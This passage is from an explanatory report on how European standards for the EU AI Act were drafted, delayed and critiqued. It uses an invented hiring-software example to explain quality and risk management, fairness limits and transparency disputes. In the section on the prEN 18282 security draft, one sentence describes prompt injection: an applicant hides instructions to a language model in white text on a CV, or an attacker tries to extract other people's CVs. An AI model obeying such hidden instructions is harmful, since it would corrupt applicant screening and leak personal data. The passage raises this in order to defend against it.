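| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
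| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for systems on the Act's own list, including screening software |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products that other EU laws cover |

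The first deadline was unrealistic. The European Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, but it based its request on a proposed law. The final text came out 14 months after the request, which left the drafters about nine months to finish work on ten subjects. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

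Adopting international standards would have been quicker, but the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own definition of risk, whereas the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

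Several other ISO/IEC documents would have had trouble meeting the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. Its criteria include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on unwanted bias, would probably fail the second because it lets each organisation set its own limits.

The checklist also calls for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on a company's competence or resources. Much of ISO/IEC 42001 would fail this criterion. But the criterion fits poorly with any standard on quality management, since Article 17 itself regulates the company.

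In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. The Commission thought the review had helped the drafters by clarifying what it expected, but this advice would have been more useful a year earlier.

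After the second missed deadline, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's standards programme postponed proposals for new AI projects on 30 September 2025, while accepting that some of them met a market need, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without the usual final vote.

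Both measures save time, but each has a drawback. The final vote is a national body's last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry. A trade union or consumer group with only one or two AI experts is less likely to have a seat in a small drafting group than in a large one.

### Regulation 2026/1744 postpones the duties

The duties for systems on the Act's own list were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

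The European Union said in the regulation's preamble that it postponed the date mainly because standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly.

An earlier plan would have tied the start of the duties to the standards. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, a transition period would have begun once harmonised standards and common specifications were in place, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date. The final law keeps only the latest date, which makes planning easier and means that delays in writing standards can no longer affect when job applicants gain legal protection. But if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have duties without an approved way to meet them.

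The duties do not apply to systems already on the market when they begin, unless the design later changes significantly. The screening company can therefore keep selling a version it already sells, but if it updates its software every month, it will have to decide each time whether the change is significant. Correcting a menu label clearly is not, and replacing the ranking model clearly is, but retraining the same model on newer applications could be argued either way.

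The regulation removes machinery, including the warehouse robot discussed under functional safety, from most of the AI Act. It requires the Commission to add matching requirements to EU machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards where these cover the same requirements.

The regulation also makes some fairness tests easier. The Act already allowed companies that sell high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when they could not detect or correct bias without it. The regulation extends this permission, under strict conditions, to the employers that use the software. Employers may now have a legal way to check a supplier's figures themselves, but the new provision does not require them to.

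### The first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

EN 18286 changes less for the screening company than CEN and CENELEC suggested when they announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything". The company can now use an approved standard to prepare for one of its duties, almost 14 months before that duty begins. In October 2026 the other standards the Commission had requested were still in development, according to the European Parliament, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose AI models. The company therefore has no presumption of conformity for its data, its accuracy or its risk management.

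EN 18286 took a little over three years from request to adoption, which missed the Commission's deadlines but was about half the European average of six years. If the other standards took six years, they would be adopted in May 2029, 17 months after the duties for screening software begin.

The missed deadlines gave the Commission one of the grounds it needs to adopt common specifications. But in February 2026 it had no plans to write any, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the Act's requirements. Guidance would help companies understand their duties but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

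### Committees and fundamental rights

The toy committee had to decide what a small child could swallow, which is a question about anatomy. A committee writing a standard on bias may have to decide how many interviews one group of applicants can lose before hiring software counts as unfair. Critics of the AI Act argue that private standards bodies should not make decisions like this.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies. Companies are free to interpret the law themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights, and the European Parliament would have no veto over their standards. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, raised a similar point in *How the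 European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes how a committee could handle such a question. The committee could answer it, but has no democratic mandate to do so. Or it could include only what everybody already agrees on, which would leave the hard choices to companies and give the public a false sense of safety. SC 42's technical report on bias is fairly close to this second option, since it lists four measures of fairness and recommends none.

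The three scholars prefer a third option, in which standards require companies to run certain tests and publish the results, so that people closer to each case can judge what is acceptable. The screening company might have to publish its selection and error rates for each applicant group. This could work quite well in hiring, because employers are liable for discrimination and have a reason to read the figures. It would work less well for a system whose buyers lose nothing when its results are bad for the people it assesses.

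The Commission's checklist makes the first option difficult because a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. For a toy, a committee can meet both criteria by specifying a cylinder. For screening software, a limit of five percentage points would remove the company's discretion, but the committee would then be interpreting how much inequality the law tolerates. Omitting the limit would leave that choice to the company.

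### Who sits on the committee

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. The Commission replied that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

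Both figures could be right. If 6 per cent of members were consultants who described themselves as independent, the business share would fall from 55 to 49 per cent. Differences in who answered the questionnaire could have a similar effect. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

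Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to spend half of every week on a draft, while a charity's expert may have only an afternoon.

Defenders of the system reply that experts only write the drafts, while national standards bodies vote on them. Under a 2022 change to EU law, only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area can make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. A large American company can send experts through its European offices, but it has no vote. This limits foreign companies' power, but it answers the complaint about democracy less well, because nobody elects the national bodies, and many are private associations with companies among their members.

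EU law also provides for the participation of four organisations that represent wider interests. The EU funds all four, but these average annual amounts cover their work on all standards, not just those on AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
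| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without taking part in technical discussions |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups |

Other groups take part, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children. These organisations have some influence, especially SBS, whose working group wrote EN 18286. But none has a vote, so they can only comment and persuade. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for the four funded organisations to take part. The trade unions' €366,000 might pay for four or five people to cover standards on many subjects, including ladders and AI.

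The Commission also defends the role of industry, arguing that companies have much of the expertise needed to translate legal duties into technical specifications and are the main users of the results. This is a good argument for having companies' engineers describe how to measure an error rate, but a poor one for letting them decide how high the rate may be, since their employers benefit from a lenient limit.

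### The Commission's review

The Commission can refuse a bad standard. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, but they have no vote and take no part in the drafting. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. Once CEN and CENELEC deliver a text, Commission staff check it against the Act, the request and the checklist. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

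The Commission says it can check whether a standard matches the law, but may not interfere with the technical content of drafts that do. This leaves a gap when technical content also determines how much protection people get, as a limit on the difference between groups of applicants does. If JTC 21 chose a limit of ten points where the Act gives no figure, the Commission would have to decide whether that choice is a technical matter for the committee or the limit is too weak to protect fundamental rights.

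The Commission has grounds to reject such a figure, because it must assess whether each standard guarantees the level of protection that the Act requires. It is unclear whether officials would use this power after years of delay. Refusing a standard would leave companies without one for longer, and the Commission has shown little interest in writing common specifications.

### Access to the texts

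An employee who wants to know her rights can read the AI Act for free, but the standards that companies use to comply with it have usually cost money. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made charging for these standards harder to defend.

The first came from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. Its floors had cracked, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone it had bought to lay under them. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the Court ruled that it could do so, because a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also pointed to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

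In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards that are part of the law.

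The Commission now accepts that it must disclose such standards. A rejected applicant should therefore be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286, but she still has no right to see the records the screening company keeps under the standard.

In the Commission's view, the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a text has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission also argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations.

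The legal argument is reasonable, but the result is odd. The public can find out who proposed an amendment to a bill in the European Parliament and how members voted. If a company's expert persuaded JTC 21 to change a "shall" to a "should", applicants could read the final wording but could not find out who had asked for the change.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested following the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

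The Commission replied that those rules would not suit a standards committee. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for a company that sells AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying the conflict rule, but not to publishing names and employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that proposal was to mention the need to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and it is hard to see why a list of participants would reduce sales of standards.

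In April 2026, Anjinho wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency remained. She noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in reading finished standards also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

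Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

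The decision clears the Commission of mismanagement but leaves the argument about delegation unresolved. The Ombudsman can examine whether the Commission supervises the standards bodies properly, but she has no authority over the bodies themselves, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Only legislators can decide to take a question away from the standards bodies.

### Proposals for reform

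In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. It would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests and clarify when common specifications can serve as a fallback. It would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared, and let the Commission make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness.

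Four years from the May 2023 request would be May 2027. On that schedule, the screening company would have had about seven months to adapt to the remaining standards before its duties began, which is tight but much better than waiting until 2029.

Clearer deadlines alone would probably achieve little, since CEN and CENELEC missed both AI deadlines even though they were clear. Interim documents look more useful. If a draft on bias settled how to define groups and measure differences between them, companies could start collecting the right data before the acceptable limit was agreed. But a provisional text could become permanent in practice, because companies that had built their tests around it would resist changes.

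The proposal also responds to critics. National and European standards bodies would have stronger obligations to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. Dedicated repositories would give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law, so readers would no longer have to request them from the Commission.

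Speed can conflict with participation, as the exceptional measures of October 2025 showed, but a shorter process would also cost a trade union or consumer group less to follow from beginning to end. The overall effect on participation would depend on whether the time was cut from idle months between meetings or from the periods for comments and votes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to examine the proposal, so it may come too late for most of the AI standards now in preparation.

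## 2025 to 2026: What the European quality and risk management standards require

While the European Parliament and the Council consider the Commission's reform, companies that sell high-risk AI systems have to prepare using the texts that already exist. EN 18286, on quality management, is a published standard. The others are still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN". The most important draft is prEN 18228, on risk management.

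CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment in October 2025, is public in full. It is for organisations that provide AI systems of any kind, while the final scope, in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides by three BSI specialists, cites clauses that the draft does not contain, so the numbering has probably changed too.

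### Quality as compliance

The draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". Under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. Naderi and colleagues were still using the draft's definition in July 2026, so it is probably in the published standard too.

Under the draft, software for screening job applications is judged by whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, which protect the applicants as well as the employer buying it. If the software cuts screening time from a week to an hour, the employer's satisfaction counts as quality under ISO 9001 but not under the draft.

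The definition also limits quality to what the law requires. If the law allowed a gap of five percentage points between groups of applicants, software with a one-point gap would have no higher quality under the definition than software with a five-point gap. The Act requires little of systems that are not high-risk, and Naderi and colleagues warn that "quality" becomes almost meaningless for them. They estimate that at a company selling only such systems, auditors could fully assess about 47 per cent of the clauses, another 37 per cent would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16 per cent would lose their purpose.

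### The compliance strategy

Under the draft, a company first identifies the legal requirements for its AI systems and decides which systems its quality management covers. It then writes a strategy for meeting the Act's requirements on quality management, data management, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The strategy must also cover the essential requirements, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

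For each essential requirement, the company can choose one or more of four approaches:

- a harmonised standard that the Official Journal has cited
- a common specification
- another standard, such as ISO/IEC TS 12791 on unwanted bias
- another technical solution, including one it has developed itself

A company that uses either of the last two has to record which essential requirements the approved texts do not cover and justify its own measures with objective evidence. Until the Commission cites more standards, the screening company will have to do this for nearly every essential requirement.

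A table in Annex ZA links the draft's clauses to the Act. It covers the duty to draw up technical documentation (the first sentence of Article 11(1)), the list of elements that a quality management system must have (Article 17(1)), and monitoring after release (Article 72). It does not cover Article 17(2), which lets companies adapt their system to their size. The link for risk management applies only if the company also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

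### From Article 17 to a test report

Article 17(1)(d) of the Act requires procedures for testing a system before, during and after its development, and a decision on how often to test. The draft repeats this duty almost word for word and adds that the company must write test plans that suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that somebody else can repeat the test. The company must then carry out the tests and keep evidence of the results.

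This settles two cases that were awkward under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who finds no test report for one of the screening company's releases can cite a clause that requires both the test and the evidence. If managers raise the limit from 10 points to 15 the day after a test, they break the rule that validation follows "planned and documented arrangements". Article 9 of the Act also requires companies to define their metrics and thresholds beforehand. But the draft sets no limit, so managers could still choose 15 points before the test.

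Under the draft, a system's requirements also must not conflict with each other. This is difficult for hiring software because equal selection rates and equal error rates usually conflict. If the company demanded both, a reviewer would have to send the requirements back, and the company would have to decide which kind of fairness it wants before anyone writes code.

Applicants and employees could have a say in that decision. The draft calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about systems such as recruitment software. But this example illustrates a clause under which the company only "should consider" consultation, so an auditor could not insist on it.

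### Data, suppliers and updates

The company needs procedures, proportionate to the risk, for everything it does with data before release, including collection, labelling, storage and deletion. The draft leaves the details to two other drafts, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on datasets. The company must also have a plan for destroying or archiving data when it retires a system. For the screening company, this data includes thousands of real CVs.

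Suppose the screening company rents a language model to read the CVs and pays another firm to label training data. The draft requires the company to set criteria for choosing such suppliers, monitor them and control what they supply through its own quality management. The company can realistically do this with a labelling firm that has three customers, but a large model developer is unlikely to let a small customer inspect its work. The company could still test each new version of the model on its own test set before switching to it.

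Under the Act, an updated system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance, or any change in the system's intended purpose. The draft lets a company describe planned changes in advance. The screening company could document its monthly retraining of the model, including the data, the tests and the limits for accepting the result.

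The draft says the description "can" include the cumulative effect of all the planned changes, so a company that left it out would still conform. The description should include it anyway. If each monthly retraining widened the gap by half a point, no single update would look alarming, but the gap would grow by six points in a year.

### After release

Monitoring must continue until nobody uses the system, and it must be "active and systematic", so the screening company cannot simply wait for complaints. If the company cannot observe the software directly, its instructions for use must require employers to do any monitoring needed to reduce a risk. For example, employers might have to report every quarter how many recommended and rejected applicants their recruiters reclassified. Suppliers rarely learn whom their customers hire, and these reports would fill some of the resulting gaps.

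Where applicable, the instructions must also describe measures that let affected people contribute to the monitoring. A rejected job applicant could then report a misread qualification through the employer. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a channel for outside complaints is optional.

A serious incident is more than an accident. The term includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the software would qualify. The company has to investigate whether its system caused the incident and report it to the authorities once it finds a causal link or a reasonably plausible one. The draft sets these maximum periods:

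| Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The clause does not specify when the period begins. Under the Act, the period begins on the day the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. That difference could matter a great deal in hiring, because it may take months of statistics to establish that software caused discrimination. The company can, however, send an incomplete report first.

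When the company finds that its system does not conform, it must inform the relevant authorities, distributors and employers, among others. The list does not include applicants, so a person rejected by faulty software would learn of the fault only if the employer or an authority told her.

### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

Annex D maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Leadership, planning, support and evaluation have counterparts. The annex lists no counterpart for the compliance strategy or for any part of the clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. The omission is slightly misleading for operation and control, because the draft took the part of that clause on correcting nonconformities from ISO/IEC 42001.

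Naderi and colleagues compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the duties in Article 17. The last column below adds the requirements in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286.

| Duty under Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001, according to Naderi and colleagues | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | Nothing | A documented strategy |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for processes, and optional controls | Requirements, tests and acceptance measures for each system |
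| Data management | Optional controls | Procedures, in proportion to risk |
| Monitoring after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system until nobody uses it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | Investigation, and reports by fixed deadlines |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Defined procedures |

"Nothing" slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 has on incidents, because it includes a control on telling users about them. But no clause requires a company to report incidents to an authority by a deadline. Naderi and colleagues also have an interest in the comparison, since BSI sells audits, training and testing. They state on one slide that every provider or user of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is wrong for screening software because its provider may do the assessment itself.

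Still, the table fairly shows the main difference: an auditor using EN 18286 has to follow each AI system from its requirements to its incident reports. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already has much of the organisation it needs, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises such companies to use a mapping between the Act's duties and their existing management system.

The European text is less strict than ISO/IEC 42001 about reporting concerns. That standard has a control that requires a way for people to report concerns about the organisation's role, and a company that excludes the control must explain why. Under the draft of EN 18286, a company "can" set up such a process. An employee who worried about the career-break gap might be more likely to find a confidential channel at a company that followed the voluntary international standard.

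### Risk management under prEN 18228

EN 18286 relies on a risk management system but does not describe one. The Commission asked for a separate standard on risk management, and JTC 21 finished a draft in December 2025. According to ETUC, the draft went to the Commission before the public enquiry and explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people. DIN, Germany's standards body, was collecting comments on the May 2026 version until 11 November 2026, so the draft may still change.

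The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation. The screening company can therefore no longer use ISO 31000's definition of risk to make a risk look small by comparing it with the company's revenue.

Article 9 of the Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. The introduction to the draft assigns the task to the provider, and the public sample from iTeh Standards sets out the order of the work. The figures and decisions in the following example are invented.

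**Acceptability criteria.** Top management adopts a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft has separate processes for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. The screening company decides that its software must never lower a score because of pregnancy, disability or another protected characteristic. For less direct effects, the rate at which the software overlooks qualified people in any group may be at most five percentage points higher than the rate for other applicants. The same limit applies to people who belong to two groups at once. The company records these criteria in a risk management file before any testing.

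**Risk analysis.** The company describes the software's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and relevant characteristics. It then looks for hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and works out how each one could reach a person. The draft distinguishes four links in this chain:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The part of the software that reads CVs learned mostly from domestic degrees |
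| Risk scenario | It treats a foreign degree as no degree |
| Hazardous situation | A retail chain uses the software, and no recruiter reads low-scoring applications |
| Harm | A qualified applicant loses an interview, possibly through indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin |

Separating the links is useful because the company can intervene at each one. The company then estimates the risk. Suppose 200 qualified people with foreign degrees apply each year, and the software overlooks 26 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of other qualified applicants. The eight-point gap means 16 more lost interviews a year.

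**Evaluation and testing.** Eight points is above the limit, so the company has to reduce the risk. The draft places testing between evaluation and control, but the process is iterative, and the company will need to test again after each change. The testing clause includes tests under real-world conditions, which may require participants' informed consent. Applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse. The company could instead ask an employer to let recruiters decide without seeing the scores, and compare the results afterwards. This protects applicants from the software's mistakes during the test but still uses their data.

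**Risk control.** The company retrains the CV reader on more foreign degrees, and the gap falls to four points. Both this gap and the remaining three-point gap for people with career breaks are within the limit.

**Overall residual risk.** The company now tests the system on applicants who have both a foreign degree and a career break. If the two effects add up, the gap for these applicants is seven points. Each risk is acceptable on its own, but the combination is not, so the company has to return to the design. It may also need more such applicants in its test set to be sure of the result.

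**Review and monitoring.** Before release, the company reviews whether it has carried out its plan. After release, it collects and reviews information and decides whether to act. If universities abroad change the names of their degrees, a gap that was acceptable in March could exceed the limit by October.

### The order of controls

The draft contains a "hierarchy of risk control", and Article 9 sets the order of preference. A provider should first eliminate or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds measures to limit the risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives users information and, where appropriate, training. The manufacturer of the warehouse robot follows much the same order.

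Retraining the CV reader to recognise foreign degrees is a design measure. It prevents eight of the 16 lost interviews at every employer that uses the software. A protective measure would send applications with an unrecognised degree to a recruiter, which helps only if the software can detect that it has not recognised the degree. The weakest option is an instruction in the manual for recruiters to check foreign degrees themselves. If recruiters follow it for a quarter of these applicants, it saves about four interviews.

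It is less clear how far a company has to go with the design. The Commission's original proposal for the Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison. The final wording, "as far as technically feasible", is narrower than "possible" but does not mention cost.

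Suppose another round of retraining would reduce the gap from four points to two but cost €50,000. The four-point gap is already within the company's five-point limit. Read literally, Article 9 still requires the company to pay for the retraining, because the improvement is technically feasible. If the article is read to include reasonableness, the company could compare the cost with the four interviews a year that the change would save. The company would be unwise to assume that it can stop improving once it meets its own limit.

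### Objective criteria without an acceptable level

prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. This rule comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The sentence in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) is almost identical, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers".

A criterion is objective in the ordinary sense if two testers with the same results reach the same verdict. A limit of 15 points is as objective as a limit of five, so requiring objective criteria does not make them strict. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for setting the criteria, but the annex is only informative, so a company can conform without following it.

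The best argument for copying this approach is its long record with medical devices. But a patient who accepts the risk of a pacemaker usually also gets the benefit, while with hiring software the employer saves time and the applicant bears the risk of a wrong rejection. Weighing benefits against risks then means weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and a company needs a stronger justification for that.

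The draft also requires companies to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A note explains that this means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If most competing products have a gap of three points, a company would struggle to defend a gap of ten. An authority can therefore compare a company's limit with industry practice, but this protects applicants poorly if the whole industry performs badly.

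The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, adds a further safeguard. An annex recommends consulting people whom a system could affect, and lists "defining risk acceptability criteria" among the possible aims. Applicants with foreign degrees could therefore help set the limit for the gap that affects them. This would answer much of the objection that the company chooses its own limit, but the annex is informative, so the company doesn't have to follow it, and the company also chooses whom to invite.

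### Severity, probability and the right to equal treatment

prEN 18228 applies the two components of risk in product safety, probability and severity, to fundamental rights. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 quotes the main definitions from an earlier working draft of prEN 18228, so their wording may have changed since. In that version, harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights. Severity does not have to be a number. To judge it, a provider considers:

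- the nature and strength of the harm
- its scale, including how many people's rights are at risk
- whether anybody can put it right (its "irremediability")
- whether it affects children or other people who are disproportionately at risk

In the foreign-degree example, the nature of the harm is unequal access to work, and its scale after the first retraining is eight people a year. Most of the harm is reversible if the applicant can ask a recruiter to review the rejection within three days, while the job is still open. Once the shop has hired somebody else, it is too late to give her the job. The review would not change the software's error rate, but it would make each error less severe under the draft's criteria, so the company has a reason to offer it.

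The method fits less well when someone has to decide what counts as harm. A burn is harmful regardless of the law, but whether a practice is indirect discrimination depends partly on whether the employer has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. For example, a shop may be allowed to require good German from sales staff, even if this excludes more applicants from some groups than from others. The company needs this legal judgement before it can count the cases and estimate a probability.

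Judging risk by the number of people affected is also a problem, because rights protect individuals. Suppose one product lowers the score of every pregnant applicant, which affects four people a year, and another scores applicants with career breaks slightly lower, which affects 30. The first product discriminates directly, which EU law allows only in narrow exceptions, however few people it affects. A provider that multiplied severity by probability could treat a rare violation as acceptable. For this reason, the screening company's first criterion contains no percentage.

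Human rights scholars have often been reluctant to quantify rights, and there is little research on how to measure the severity of an infringement. One reply is that refusing to estimate does not protect anyone. All screening software makes some mistakes, and an estimate at least shows whether a new version makes fewer of them, and for whom. The draft also allows severity to be described without numbers.

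This is a convincing defence of using risk management to compare products, choose controls and decide which problem to treat first, but it is much less convincing for deciding what is acceptable. Eight lost interviews are better than 16, but that comparison doesn't show whether losing eight is compatible with the right to non-discrimination. Annex C of prEN 18228, which is also only informative, covers acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and how the protection of those rights varies.

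### Logging, oversight and cybersecurity

Two other drafts supply measures that the risk process may call for. One of them, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight. It went to public enquiry in May 2026, and prEN 18228 incorporates some or all of its content into the risk management requirements by reference. For the screening company, a useful log would record which version of the software scored an application, what score it gave and whether a recruiter changed the result. Without that record, nobody could find the applicants a faulty version had rejected. Transparency would include telling recruiters how often the software misreads foreign degrees, and oversight would include giving them the means and the time to overrule it.

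The other draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), deals with attacks and was open for comment from May to July 2026. It covers attempts to manipulate training data or ready-made components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. For example, an applicant might hide instructions to a language model in white text on a white page, or an attacker might try to extract other people's CVs. According to its scope, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal. A committee can write such criteria more easily for security, since it doesn't have to decide what counts as fair.

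## 2023 to 2026: Interoperability and adoption outside the European Union

The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, refers to an international draft on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Companies that never sell in the EU can use the international text too. Supporters of shared standards often say that these standards make AI "interoperable", which can mean that systems and organisations can exchange data and records (technical interoperability) or that a company can use the same evidence under several sets of rules (regulatory interoperability).

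### Common formats for data, logs, models and incidents

SC 42 has five projects relevant to technical interoperability. Their development stages come from ISO's June 2026 list, except for ISO/IEC 24970. The standards website StandICT.eu still listed that project as a final draft in September, in *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
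| ISO/IEC 8183 | The life cycle of data | Published |
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1 to 6 | Data quality: terms, measures, management, processes, governance and visualisation | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logs of events in AI systems | Final draft |
| ISO/IEC 25623 | Descriptions of machine learning models | Early drafting |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data elements for incident reports | Early drafting |

ISO/IEC 8183 gives organisations a common description of the stages that data passes through, and ISO/IEC 5259 helps them describe its quality. Suppose the company that sells applicant-screening software buys 100,000 old applications from a recruitment agency, which calls them 98 per cent complete based on names and job histories. The company wants to fix how its software treats foreign degrees, but only 70,000 applications state where the applicant studied, so for this purpose the data is 70 per cent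 complete. If both sides used the same measure and named the fields it covered, the company would notice this before paying.

ISO/IEC 25623 could do something similar for models. An employer could compare two products more easily if both suppliers described the purpose, training data and known weaknesses of their models under the same headings.

### A log entry and the comparisons it allows

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, lists five parts that a log entry can have. Here is an invented entry from the screening software.

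| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
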